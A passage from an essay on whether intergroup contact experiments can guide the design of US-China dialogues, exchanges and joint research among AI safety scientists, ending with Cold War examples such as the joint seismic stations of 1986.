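| 0.15 | Clochard, pre-registered studies | 700 |
| 0.08 | Lowe, contact alone | 2,450 |
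| 0.05 | Lowe, upper figure in the 2024 draft | 6,300 |

Suppose 40 researchers apply for a dialogue and the convener draws lots, so that 20 attend and 20 wait for the next one. With groups of this size, the smallest effect the convener could reliably detect is about 0.9, more than ten times Lowe's average.

If the dialogue's true effect were 0.08, the convener would have about a 6 per cent chance of a significant result, compared with 5 per cent if the dialogue did nothing. Nearly a quarter of those significant results would wrongly suggest that the dialogue had done harm. Any significant result in the right direction would be at least nearly eight times the true effect. A funder should therefore not cancel a dialogue because a survey of 40 people found no change, or renew it because the survey found a large one.

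Conveners can improve their odds of detecting an effect a little by questioning everyone beforehand. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, they need only about half as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.08 would still take some 1,250 people in each group, and with 40 researchers in total, conveners could detect only effects of about 0.6 or larger. Conveners could also agree on the same questions and pool their results. Without the earlier answers, they would need 2,450 people in each group, or more than 120 dialogues of this size. In practice they would need more, because people who attend the same meeting influence one another, so they are not fully independent cases.

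### Students, neighbours and recruits

Few participants in these experiments resemble senior scientists. Of the 61 papers that Clochard pooled, 22 studied university students or young adults, 13 studied children or adolescents, and 5 studied army recruits. Fifteen covered adults in general, and six covered specific groups of adults, such as shopkeepers. Participants in Lowe's collection are older, with an average age above 25 in about half of the experiments, but several of the oldest samples had very brief contact. In one American study, participants were about 50 on average and had only a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser at the door. Neither review lists an experiment on scientists from rival states.

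Contact may change scientists' attitudes less than it changes younger people's. Clochard found smaller effects among people over 25 than among students and children. But studies of adults also tended to be larger, and larger studies report smaller effects at any age, so it is unclear whether age itself explains the difference.

Many senior researchers have also worked with colleagues from the other country, so a dialogue only adds to contact they already have. The Indian camp is a useful comparison because some boys were in teams of five Hindus and five Muslims, and others in teams of eight Hindus and two Muslims. Going to the camp improved relations, but being in a more evenly mixed team made no further difference for the boys as a whole. Lowe, who helped run the experiment, found some evidence that the camp worked partly because of lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation.

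Contact might also change scientists' attitudes more than it changed those of the people in these studies. Scientists share training and often a research problem, which a Hindu and a Muslim from the same village may not, and they can quickly judge each other's competence. But nobody has tested whether these things make contact more effective.

The biggest difference between scientists from rival states and participants in contact studies is what they need to change their minds about. Norwegian recruits who shared rooms with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, which they could observe every day, but did not change their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Scientists at a three-day meeting can likewise judge whether a colleague is careful and honest, but not how the colleague's laboratory would behave under pressure.

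## Setting the conditions of the meetings

A convener can decide who chairs a meeting, what the participants work on and whose results count. The usual guide to these decisions is Allport's four conditions (equal status, common goals, cooperation and the support of authorities), though the evidence for them is weaker than their fame suggests. In the 2024 draft, Lowe picked out 16 in-person experiments that met all four conditions, and their average effect was hardly larger than that of the full set. Comparisons between experiments prove little, because their settings, such as a sports league and a school, differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from experiments that vary one condition and hold the rest constant. Lowe describes some for the first three conditions, but none for the support of authorities.

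### Common goals

Lowe tested the importance of common goals by running cricket leagues in India, randomly assigning men to teams of their own caste or mixed teams, and randomly choosing which teams played each other. Lowe could therefore compare having men from other castes as team-mates with having them as opponents. Men whose team-mates all came from other castes later picked about 50 per cent more other-caste players for a future match. Facing other castes as opponents seemed to make relations worse, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

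Some players earned money for their own performance and others for their team's. Sharing a team improved relations about as much in both groups, so a little rivalry between teammates with a common goal did not undo the benefit.

The organiser of an exercise decides whether two research groups are team-mates or opponents. Teams from Shanghai and Boston are opponents during the exercise if they try to break each other's verification tools, but team-mates if they form mixed teams to break a tool that someone else built. Personal ambition is probably less of a problem. Judging by the cricketers, two members of a mixed team could compete to find the most flaws and still get on better afterwards.

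### Cooperation

In *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, Ghosh (2023) studied 586 men at a food factory in West Bengal who were randomly assigned to mixed Hindu and Muslim teams or all-Hindu teams for four months. Some teams did jobs that required constant coordination. On a fast conveyor belt, for example, each man picked up every second or third item, so if one fell behind, the whole line had to slow down. Other jobs required much less coordination. In the mixing room, one man weighed ingredients, another arranged buckets of flour and a third did the mixing.

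Working in mixed teams improved Hindus' attitudes to Muslims only in jobs that required constant coordination. Ghosh scored Hindus' comfort in communicating with Muslims from 0 to 1. In the closely coordinated jobs, Hindus in mixed teams scored 0.18 higher than those in Hindu-only teams. In the looser jobs they scored 0.08 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Ghosh could not run the same test on Muslims because they were always in mixed teams.

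Mixing improved attitudes in the jobs that needed close coordination, but it also caused trouble there. At first, production lines with mixed teams in those jobs produced over 20 per cent less than lines with mixed teams in jobs that needed less coordination. By the end of the fourth month the gap was below 1 per cent. Ghosh's explanation is that many Hindus had never worked with Muslims and underestimated how hard they worked. The Muslims put in extra effort early on and were more willing to give up their breaks for team-mates, and the Hindus gradually changed their minds. If so, the Muslim minority made most of the effort to get along.

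For AI scientists, this suggests choosing a task that neither side can finish alone, and allowing months for it. If researchers adjust to each other as slowly as these factory workers did, a three-day workshop would end while the friction was near its worst. The organiser should also notice who is making concessions. If the Chinese members of a project always work in English and always take the midnight calls, the arrangement may be unfair to them even if the project runs smoothly.

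### Equal status

Greene, Rossiter, Seira and Simpser tested the effect of equal status in an online experiment with 2,454 people in Mexico, which Lowe describes. Supporters of opposing parties spent ten minutes in pairs, answering trivia questions and discussing whether their fellow citizens cared more about friendship or professional success. The researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards a reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people behave more tolerantly towards the other party's supporters immediately afterwards, but only the effect of equal status lasted.

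If this holds for scientists, a questionnaire on the last day of a workshop could miss the difference between a fair meeting and an unfair one. Participants might leave a one-sided meeting in good spirits and be no more tolerant a few months later. Status in the experiment meant whose answers counted, which is separate from how politely people treat each other. A dialogue in which American researchers write the statement and Chinese researchers may only suggest changes has the same flaw as the unequal pairs, however courteous everyone is. This is only one experiment, on ten-minute encounters, but equal say is easy for an organiser to arrange.

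### Support from authorities

The evidence that official support helps comes mostly from field studies, like those of the Merchant Marine and the segregated college in Alabama, where many other conditions also differed. An experiment would be hard to arrange because few ministries would let researchers choose at random which meetings to approve.

Some survey evidence links contact more strongly to better attitudes when the people around a respondent do not approve of it. Van Assche, Swart and colleagues (2023) report this pattern in *Intergroup Contact Is Reliably Associated With Reduced Prejudice*, based on five studies that had measured such approval. These studies measured contact in daily life, and people who make friends across a divide despite disapproval may be unusually open-minded to begin with. Van Assche and colleagues still think that planned meetings need a supportive climate.

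A convener has no good estimate of how much official support adds to goodwill. The case for seeking that support is mainly practical, because without it, scientists who expect trouble at home may decline the invitation, or come and say nothing.

### Good conditions without good results

The Norwegian barracks met all four conditions about as well as an organiser could hope. Recruits held the same rank, shared their unit's goals, had to cooperate to complete their tasks and lived under officers who enforced the rules. But their attitudes changed little, or not for long. The Hungarian seating plans had no clear effect on ethnic discrimination or friendships. Lowe also cites a job-training programme in Afghanistan that gave locals and migrants more than 300 hours together. Locals' attitudes and behaviour towards migrants did not change, and the estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable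 effect unlikely.

The cooperation condition could explain the Hungarian result. Pupils who share a desk can each do their own work without relying on each other, like the men in the mixing room. But this does not explain the result in the barracks, where recruits had to work together. Allport's conditions may well help, but they do not guarantee a result.

Extra contact can backfire even under good conditions. At the Indian youth camp, boys with more team-mates of the other religion were 0.22 standard deviations less willing than boys with fewer to play with a stranger of that religion. Hindus, the larger group, accounted for the difference, as the Lebanese did in the study of Lebanese and Syrian adolescents. For Hindus, more contact meant an evenly split team instead of one with only two Muslims.

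Contact may work less well when participants are split evenly between two groups. When Indonesia resettled people from different ethnic groups, communities of many small groups integrated better than those with a few large ones. In German classrooms, native pupils favoured their own group most when about half of their classmates were immigrants. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both give reason to doubt the usual diplomatic arrangement of two delegations of equal size.

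### Bad encounters

Most research on contact has studied pleasant or at least civil encounters. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of 152,985 people that also covered unpleasant encounters. Good contact had a correlation of 0.23 with lower prejudice, while bad contact had a correlation of 0.37 with higher prejudice. Squared, these correlations mean that good contact shares about 5 per cent of its variation with prejudice, and bad contact about 14 per cent. Good encounters are usually more common, so their combined effect could still be larger than that of bad ones.

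Paolini and colleagues think avoidance explains the difference. Someone who enjoys meeting a foreign colleague will meet others and end up with a varied, moderate impression of them. After an insult, the same person might stay away and never revise a bad opinion. If so, bad contact should do the most damage where people are free to avoid the other group.

The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Paolini and colleagues tested eight measures of how much choice people had. Four fitted the prediction, two made little difference and two contradicted it. One of the two that contradicted it, whether people could opt out of the contact itself, is the closest to a convener's situation. The gap between the effects of bad and good contact was widest when people could not opt out, although only seven samples covered bad contact of this kind. Making everyone stay is therefore a risky way to handle a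 quarrel.

These are correlations, and part of the link may arise because prejudiced people provoke quarrels or remember neutral meetings as hostile. Van Assche and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in 14 studies, where good contact typically had the larger association. The two analyses are hard to reconcile. Paolini and colleagues had many more samples of bad contact, and preparing for a quarrel takes little effort, so a convener should plan as if one bad encounter could outweigh a good one.

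### Contact under threat

Scientists from rival states may arrive already thinking of the other country as a danger. Van Assche and colleagues found that contact was about as closely linked to better attitudes among people who felt highly threatened by the other group (0.19) as among people who did not (0.18). Their data on threat came from 27 studies, most of them surveys that cannot show whether contact improved attitudes. People who felt threatened also had worse attitudes overall, and attitudes were more strongly linked to threat than to contact.

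The threats in these surveys were mostly about jobs, political power or values, and none was much like the fear that a rival's laboratory will build a dangerous system first. Still, the result is a reason not to invite only people who are relaxed about the other country.

A sudden crisis may have a different effect from a steady feeling of threat. During Ghosh's experiment, India passed the Citizenship Amendment Act and riots followed in New Delhi. In that period, mixed teams did worse even in the looser jobs, where mixing had otherwise made no clear difference. If a crisis breaks out a week before a workshop, the organiser should expect more friction in the joint work than the participants' usual attitudes would suggest.

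### Perspective-taking conversation

Perspective-taking means deliberately imagining a situation from someone else's point of view. Two political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, tested whether a short conversation that included it could reduce prejudice against transgender people. Canvassers in Florida went door to door and discussed either transgender people or recycling. Some of the canvassers were transgender, so the experiment could separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of meeting a transgender person.

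The conversation had a much larger effect than the meeting. Lowe reports that the conversation raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations for at least three months, and that it worked about as well when the canvasser was not transgender. Three later experiments found effects about half as large. When Lowe reanalysed the data, meeting a transgender canvasser had an effect of 0.1 at the first follow-up in Florida and no clear effect otherwise. Meeting an immigrant canvasser made attitudes slightly worse.

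Lowe's explanation is that these conversations make people think hard about their own attitudes, whereas ordinary contact leaves them to absorb a lesson unprompted. One of the later experiments supports this explanation, because a conversation that used only arguments had no effect. The explanation also fits Pettigrew and Tropp's finding that empathy accounts for much more of the link between contact and lower prejudice than knowledge does. A day of lectures on each country's AI policy mainly adds knowledge.

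Conversation within one's own group may also be useful. In Chennai, India, people choosing a worker for a free grocery delivery were 32 per cent less likely to pick a transgender worker, but those who had first discussed such choices with two neighbours did not discriminate. Supporters of transgender workers spoke up more than opponents in these discussions, and people who only listened changed about as much as those who took part. In Nigeria, however, men who attended job training only with others of their own religion later discriminated more against people of the other religion than men who had no training. A delegation's private meeting before a workshop could therefore help or harm, depending on what its members say there.

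Other attempts to change attitudes through structured activities had briefer effects. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* tested a single structured online session between opponents, and the improvement in attitudes was short-lived. Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity*, summarises a paper in which 77 treatments for hostility between supporters of rival parties had modest effects that soon disappeared. The canvassing results are unusually good, so a convener should not count on matching them.

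For AI scientists, the exercise should address each side's suspicion that the other's laboratories will cut corners. An American researcher could describe how a decision to release a model probably looks from inside a Chinese laboratory, including the deadlines, the competitors and the officials who want results. A Chinese colleague would correct the description, and then they would swap roles. Using an old, public case would protect both sides' secrets.

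### A checklist for a US-China safety workshop

Suppose twelve researchers from the United States, twelve from China and six from other countries plan to meet in Singapore for three days and start a four-month project to test whether AI systems can copy themselves without human permission. The experiments above involved cricketers, factory workers, voters and others, so every item below is an inference from people in quite different situations.

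1. Get official permission in writing about three months ahead. It should state what each participant may discuss, which software and data they may share, and whether they may continue the project after going home. Lawyers on both sides should check the export rules. If only one side gets permission for the joint tests, replace them with a task that both may do. Otherwise one group will work while the other watches. The organiser also needs a plan in case a government later withdraws its support.

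2. Invite some sceptics personally. In Brazil, Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, found that the most hostile partisans avoided talking to the other side, so an open call for volunteers will probably miss the people whose views have most room to change. The six participants from other countries should join the mixed teams, so that the workshop does not become two equal blocs with an audience.

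3. Let both sides write the agenda, and begin with a narrow disagreement. de Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, paired 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute online chats about a contentious issue. Sympathy for the other party's voters rose, but less when the two had been further apart on the issue. The first morning could therefore go to what counts as self-copying, with the perspective-taking exercise in the afternoon. Chip restrictions and military AI can wait until the second day. Leaving them out altogether would repeat the mistake of the Brotherhood Dinners. The organiser should not expect discussion alone to produce agreement, since de Jong found no clear change in opinions.

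4. Give everyone the same computing power and the same model. If the Americans can use 1,000 advanced chips and the Chinese 100, the Americans' results will dominate the project whatever the seating plan. All teams could instead use one set of machines in Singapore, with equal hours and a model that anyone can download. If the law forbids that, they can choose a model small enough for both sides to run at home. The price is that the results will reveal less about the most advanced systems. Within each mixed team, the Chinese members could design a test that the Americans run, and then swap, so that neither half can finish alone.

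5. Do not make English the only working language. Interpreters should cover the full sessions in both directions, and each small team needs at least one member who is fluent in both languages. Participants can write down their main points before a discussion, which helps those who need longer to form a sentence. In de Jong's experiment, people who felt included in the discussion tended to show larger effects, although that is only a correlation. The teams should draft any joint statement in English and Chinese at the same time, and argue about differences in meaning before anyone signs.

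6. Appoint one chair from each country, with equal power. They can take turns running sessions, but no finding should enter the final report unless both approve it. This is the nearest equivalent to the Mexican pairs whose answers counted equally. The chairs should also agree beforehand on how to handle an accusation of spying or bad faith. They could stop the session, talk to each person privately and let anyone leave without having to explain. One of them should then call that person within a week, because someone who leaves angry may never come back to form a better opinion.

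7. Fix the dates of the project calls before anyone flies home, and alternate the hours so that both sides share the late nights. Expect complaints and slow work in the first month. In Ghosh's factory the early losses took four months to disappear, so a funder who reviews the project after six weeks could cancel it just as the teams are learning to work together.

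## Checking whether goodwill reaches the other country

An American researcher may make Chinese friends at a workshop without changing their opinion of China, because people often treat those they like as exceptions. If the friends studied in California, speak fluent English and worry about AI safety, the researcher may decide that they are unlike other Chinese scientists.

Scientists who come to trust the foreign colleagues they meet are sometimes right not to extend that trust to the rest of the country. Chinese scientists who accept an invitation to a safety dialogue probably care more about safety than colleagues who stayed at home. An American who met twelve of them and decided that Chinese laboratories in general are careful would be relying on a biased sample. A professor in Beijing also has no say over what a military laboratory does, so an American can like the professor and still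 reasonably fear the laboratory. But a safety norm has to cover many laboratories whose staff will never attend a dialogue, so researchers need some reason to expect good conduct from people they have not met.

### The people met and the rest of the group

In the 2024 draft, Lowe found that contact had an average effect of about 0.16 standard deviations on outcomes that could include the people a participant had met, such as the number of friends from the other group. The average effect was about 0.03 standard deviations on outcomes that concerned the group in general, such as feelings about immigrants.

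The higher estimate comes from only six experiments, and its margin of error runs from −0.04 to 0.36. But Lowe found a similar gap when comparing the two kinds of outcome within the same experiments, so differences between settings are unlikely to explain the gap.

Pettigrew and Tropp had reached the opposite conclusion in 2006. In the studies they collected, contact had similar effects on attitudes to the people met, to their whole group and to groups that had taken no part. But few of those studies were experiments. Tolerant people tend to think well of foreigners in general, so if they were also more likely to seek contact, the same pattern could appear even if contact changed nobody.

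The result of Lowe's own cricket leagues in India fell between the two. Men on mixed-caste teams also traded with and befriended men of other castes from other teams. These effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village's social network. Among AI researchers, a participant's goodwill might likewise extend to a new friend's colleagues but not to laboratories outside that circle.

### Football teams in Iraq

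*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes an experiment that shows the gap most clearly. In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes into Iraqi Kurdistan, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped. Mousa recruited amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players, chosen at random to be either Muslims or fellow Christians. The Muslim players had also fled ISIS, and local Christian leaders supported the leagues.

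Christians from mixed teams were far more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. They were also 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Fifteen per cent of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood, so the players were not just staying with old team-mates.

Mousa found no clear change in behaviour or attitudes outside football. Every player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city 40 minutes' drive away, and an invitation to a mixed dinner. Each could also give $1 to a Christian organisation or to a charity that served both religions. Christians from mixed teams behaved much like the others in all three cases. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and no less likely to blame Muslims for Christian suffering.

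Part of this gap may exist because, as Mousa points out, a trip to Mosul takes more time, fuel and courage than a vote for a fellow player. The all-Christian teams also had some contact with Muslim players in their leagues, which could have hidden a small effect on behaviour off the field.

In Mousa's study, Christians whose mixed teams reached the final did behave more tolerantly towards Muslim strangers, whereas success in an all-Christian team made little difference. Mousa had not planned this comparison, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a joint project that solves a problem could build more goodwill towards outsiders than one that is merely pleasant.

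The other exception was a measure of national unity, on which Christians from mixed teams scored 0.43 standard deviations higher, mainly because they agreed more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary. They accepted this general principle without becoming more comfortable with Muslim neighbours. Scientists could likewise sincerely sign a joint statement that AI safety concerns all humanity and still distrust the other country's laboratories.

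### Scientists or representatives of a country

Organisers of meetings between American and Chinese scientists must decide how much to emphasise nationality. Participants who meet simply as scientists may relax sooner, but they have less reason to connect a good impression of each other with the other country. Emphasising nationality strengthens that connection but also increases tension.

Some psychologists advise playing down group labels so that people get to know each other as individuals. Hewstone (2009), in *Living Apart, Living Together?*, objects that a person who no longer seems to belong to the other group cannot improve anyone's opinion of that group. In 1986, he and Rupert Brown had proposed that group membership stay noticeable during contact and that the people who meet seem typical of their groups.

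Hewstone describes an experiment in which Dutch school students worked on a task with a Turkish partner, who was secretly helping the researchers. The experimenter mentioned the partner's ethnicity at the start, halfway through or not at all. Students in all three groups liked the partner equally, but those who heard the partner's ethnicity mentioned at either point rated Turkish people in general more favourably than those who did not.

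In a survey of 131 Hindu and Muslim students in Bangladesh, those who experienced contact more as a meeting between religions than between individuals felt more anxious about it. Anxiety accounts for much of the link between contact and prejudice, so making nationality prominent could have a similar drawback. It would presumably also help a bad impression spread, so an organiser should be more careful about raising nationality in a meeting that is already going badly.

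Another approach is to encourage two groups to think of themselves as one larger group, so that people favour former outsiders as they do their own side. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed this idea as the common ingroup identity model. An American and a Chinese researcher, for example, might both come to see themselves as members of one group that tests dangerous models. In *Intergroup Contact*, a review of the field, Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami (2003) acknowledge that such an identity may not last after the meeting. They add that a single shared identity may do more for relations between the people present, but keeping the original groups noticeable should help goodwill spread beyond them.

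Their compromise is a "dual identity", in which people see themselves as members of different groups on the same team. Among students in the United States, a common identity best explained the benefits of contact for white students, while a dual identity best explained them for ethnic minorities. If the same holds at a workshop run in English and by American academic customs, the message "we are all just scientists" may appeal more to the American participants than to the Chinese ones.

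Hewstone and Brown's solution was to give each group a distinct role in a shared task. In a project on whether a model gives dangerous advice, Chinese researchers could lead the tests in Chinese and American researchers could lead the tests in English, so nationality would stay visible in the work. Participants can leave national topics until they know each other, since in the Dutch experiment mentioning ethnicity halfway through worked as well as mentioning it at the start.

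An engineer from a Chinese company who has never lived abroad is much harder to invite than a professor who spent ten years in California. But the engineer is more typical, and so would give Americans a better reason to revise their view of Chinese laboratories.

Goodwill may also spread to people who stay at home. Hewstone reports that people who know of a friendship between a member of their own group and an outsider tend to be less prejudiced, even after accounting for their own contact with outsiders. A colleague who hears about such a friendship knows little about the foreign friend except nationality, and doesn't have to worry about an awkward conversation. A grant could therefore pay participants to describe the joint work to their own laboratories, at little extra cost. Much of the evidence for all these ideas comes from surveys and from experiments that predate pre-registration,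 so it is more useful for choosing between two designs than for predicting how much either will achieve.

### American students abroad

Few researchers have tested contact between people from different countries. *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (Jones, 2014) compared 286 American students who had just spent a term abroad with 285 who were about to leave. The students came from eleven universities, and the comparison was made over the winter of 2008–09. Both groups had chosen to go abroad, so a taste for travel could not explain a difference between them. However, the study did not follow the same students before and after their trip, and students were not randomly assigned to go first. More of the returned students were in their final year, which Jones allowed for in the analysis.

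Students rated how threatening they would find their host country in three imaginary situations, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

| If the host country | About to leave | Just returned | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| became an economic superpower | 3.22 | 2.84 | −0.25 |
| had a more advanced military than the United States | 3.62 | 3.25 | −0.29 |
| developed the next generation of nuclear weapons | 4.26 | 3.63 | −0.61 |

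The estimates in the last column adjust for university, destination, year of study and other differences. Only the nuclear result remains clearly larger than chance would explain, at about 0.35 standard deviations.

Students who had returned felt less threatened, but they did not feel a greater sense of community with their hosts. They thought they shared fewer values with their hosts than students about to leave did, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. They felt no warmer towards the host culture and did not consider its people more trustworthy, though they were somewhat more willing to ask a stranger in a café there to watch a laptop. They were also prouder of the United States and felt about five points warmer towards American culture on a 100-point scale, but they were not clearly more likely to think their country superior to others.

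Jones suggests that contact may teach people that differences are real but need not be dangerous. Jones also raises the possibility that the students came home more confident that the United States would remain dominant. The study provides limited evidence about rivals because the most popular destinations were Spain, France, Italy and Britain. A student who worries less about a hypothetical Italian bomb after a term in Florence may still worry just as much about a Chinese one.

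A sense of community can grow in other circumstances. In *Contact and Community*, Stoeckel (2016) followed 1,206 German students who studied elsewhere in the European Union and 291 who stayed in Germany. Identification with Europe rose by 0.15 standard deviations among those who spent one term abroad and 0.29 among those who spent two, but did not clearly change among those who stayed. The one-term students' gain had not faded five months after they came home, although more than half of the students who went abroad had left the study by then.

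Students who spent more time with other foreign students became more European in outlook. Stoeckel found no clear link for time spent with their hosts, but the two estimates were too close to show that one kind of contact works better. All the students were already citizens of the European Union, so they had an existing shared identity to strengthen. American and Chinese scientists share a profession but not a political community, so the result supports building a professional identity more than it supports expecting a common civic one.

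### A survey partner and a stranger's diary

In *Humanizing the Other*, political scientists Sichen Li and Weiyi Shi ran the same survey in the United States and China at the same time. A control group only gave its opinion of the other country, and about 59 per cent of its Americans and 65 per cent of its Chinese viewed that country unfavourably. Other respondents first learned that the researchers had paired them with someone in the other country. Some also received personal details about their partner, such as a liking for chocolate ice cream.

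Having a partner raised favourable views of the other country by 12.2 percentage points among Americans and 7.9 among Chinese, according to Georgetown University's *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment in the United States and China* (2021). But respondents who learned that the partner disliked their country viewed the other country more negatively than the control group did.

This experiment tested the effect of imagining a person on the other side, since nobody in it had a conversation. Politeness could also explain much of the gain, because some respondents knew their partner would see their answers, and people often soften an opinion when a foreigner is listening. The negative result is probably more useful in practice, because one participant's open contempt for the other country could affect how people feel about that participant's whole country.

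People may be less swayed by politeness when they read about someone's ordinary life. In *Together from afar*, Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues (2019) asked ten American and ten Pakistani students to keep a diary for a week. They then sent translated entries to 200 other students, half in each country. For seven days, each reader followed one diarist from either their own country or the other. The researchers told readers that the study was about memory. Most entries described ordinary things such as meals, lectures and time with family.

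Readers of foreign diaries came to see the two cultures as closer, by 0.32 standard deviations, while the views of people who read diaries from their own country did not change. One of the four questions behind that result asked how familiar the other people felt, and reading about one of them for a week would raise that score almost automatically. The evidence on stereotypes is less direct. The researchers estimated that the more readers came to see the cultures as close, the less they endorsed stereotypes. They measured all this at the end of the week, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

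Workshop organizers could use the same method at little expense. Before a workshop, an engineer in Shanghai and one in Boston could each write a week of diary entries about deciding whether a model was ready for release, leaving out anything secret. People who never travel could read the entries too. Jackson and colleagues studied students' daily routines, so it is not known whether work diaries would reduce suspicion between laboratories.

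### Which changes would help a safety norm

For a safety norm, lower perceived threat probably matters more than affection or a shared identity. A laboratory in Boston might delay a risky model if it expected its rivals in Shanghai to do the same. If it fears they will press ahead, delay will look foolish, however much the researchers like each other. Jones's research on students suggests that people can become less fearful while still thinking their hosts have different values.

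Perceived threat also affects what the public wants from its government. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* reports an experiment, set against China's rise, in which messages about threats raised support for an assertive foreign policy among both Democrats and Republicans. A politician who wants to restrain AI development jointly with China would find it easier if voters were less frightened, but reassuring a few dozen scientists will not change public opinion.

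Less fear can also do harm, because a researcher who stops worrying about Chinese laboratories may see no need for a common rule or may stop asking for inspections. Contact should reduce researchers' fear that the other side will cheat, but only as far as the evidence justifies, and without reducing their fear of what a badly tested AI system could do.

Shared identity still plays a narrow role. Researchers need to believe that laboratories in both countries count as responsible ones and should behave accordingly. They can believe this without feeling like citizens of one world or giving up pride in their own country. The dilemma about nationality is less severe for safety norms than for friendship between peoples, because meeting as scientists may weaken the link to a country while strengthening the professional identity that a norm could attach to.

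Goodwill formed at a meeting has to compete with what people hear at home, and a three-day workshop is a small influence compared with a decade of negative coverage. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* traces how CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020. *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) found that China's official *People's Daily* and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu both became more negative about the United States from 2011 to 2022.

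To measure how far goodwill has spread, a convener could ask participants, before the workshop and again six months after it, how likely a laboratory is to delay a model that has failed a danger test. Participants would answer for three laboratories in the other country: one whose staff attend the workshop, one they have had no contact with, and one run by the military. If only the first answer improves, goodwill hasn't spread beyond the people they met. If all three improve equally, participants may be assuming that institutions are as trustworthy as a friend who knows nothing about them.

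Behaviour would be better evidence, provided that the choices being compared are equally easy to make. Mousa could not fully determine whether people stayed away from Mosul because they were reluctant to deal with strangers or because of the price of the trip. A convener could avoid this problem by giving each participant a small budget of computing time to help foreign laboratories check their safety tests, and requiring the same paperwork whether or not the laboratory receiving help had taken part.

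## Choosing between dialogues, exchanges and joint research

Dialogues mostly produce ideas and agreed wording. Exchanges produce people who know how the other side works, and joint research can produce data that both sides trust. The practical demands and the risk of revealing sensitive information rise in roughly that order. Participants in a dialogue choose what to mention, whereas a visiting researcher sees whatever the laboratory doesn't restrict. Joint research can take several years, needs equipment and government permits, and may reveal how each side's technology works.

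The Cold War is a better guide to choosing between dialogues, exchanges and joint research than experiments on contact are, because American and Soviet scientists tried all three. The experiments mostly measure changes in attitude, while the three forms differ mainly in their other results.

### Ideas that came out of dialogues

In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against ballistic missiles would not stop a determined attacker and would speed up the arms race. They proposed a treaty to limit such defences. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government, as von Hippel recounts in *Arms Control Physics* (1989). The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972.

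At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist who had written a book on uranium markets, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. It supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations from 1993 to 2013 and brought in roughly $17 billion. To bring the deal about, Neff also needed a newspaper article, sympathetic officials and a supportive senator.

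It helped that the listeners could check both ideas themselves, without taking an American's word for them. Artsimovich could work through the physics of missile defence, and Mikhailov's ministry could do the uranium calculations. Dialogue is much weaker when the disagreement is about something only one side can see.

### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada

The dispute over a nuclear test ban was of this kind. American opponents of a ban claimed that a huge cavern could muffle a Soviet test by a factor of 300, which von Hippel and his co-authors call an exaggeration. To check such claims, seismologists needed to know how well the rock near the test sites carried vibrations.

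They also had a promising technique for detecting small nuclear tests, which was to measure high-frequency ground vibrations. A Norwegian array's recording from 14 September 1979 shows a distant earthquake at 1.2 to 3.2 vibrations per second, and a sharp peak from a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan at 3.2 to 5.2. High-frequency vibrations fade quickly with distance, so instruments close to a test site should pick up smaller explosions.

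Several people independently had the idea of local stations. The American seismologist Charles Archambeau designed a network for an international group of parliamentarians. In October 1985 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed a private laboratory, paid for by worried citizens and organisations, to detect explosions. Thomas Cochran was developing a similar plan at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

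At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought his government's approval over the weekend and then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chair, Adrian DeWind. The project was unofficial, but it needed both governments' cooperation. DeWind's contacts in the Reagan administration helped the team get permission to ship seismometers to the Soviet Union and to build on federal land in Nevada.

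The seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They measured background noise at the surface, including on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the site, and put permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to avoid this noise. Two years later, Soviet seismologists were able to go to Nevada.

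The Soviet moratorium lasted through 1986, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record. Instead, the teams used chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the ground transmitted a signal. If seismologists know the size and location of an explosion and how strongly it registers, they can estimate the size of a later one from its signal.

The House vote of August 1986 came about a month after the equipment arrived. That was too early for the data to have mattered much, so members were presumably responding to the access itself. Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked on the measure with Representative Edward Markey. In 1987 Velikhov and Cochran took three members of the House and two journalists to see a station. The law that stopped American tests in 1992 required the government to start negotiating a full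 ban.

### The Black Sea experiment

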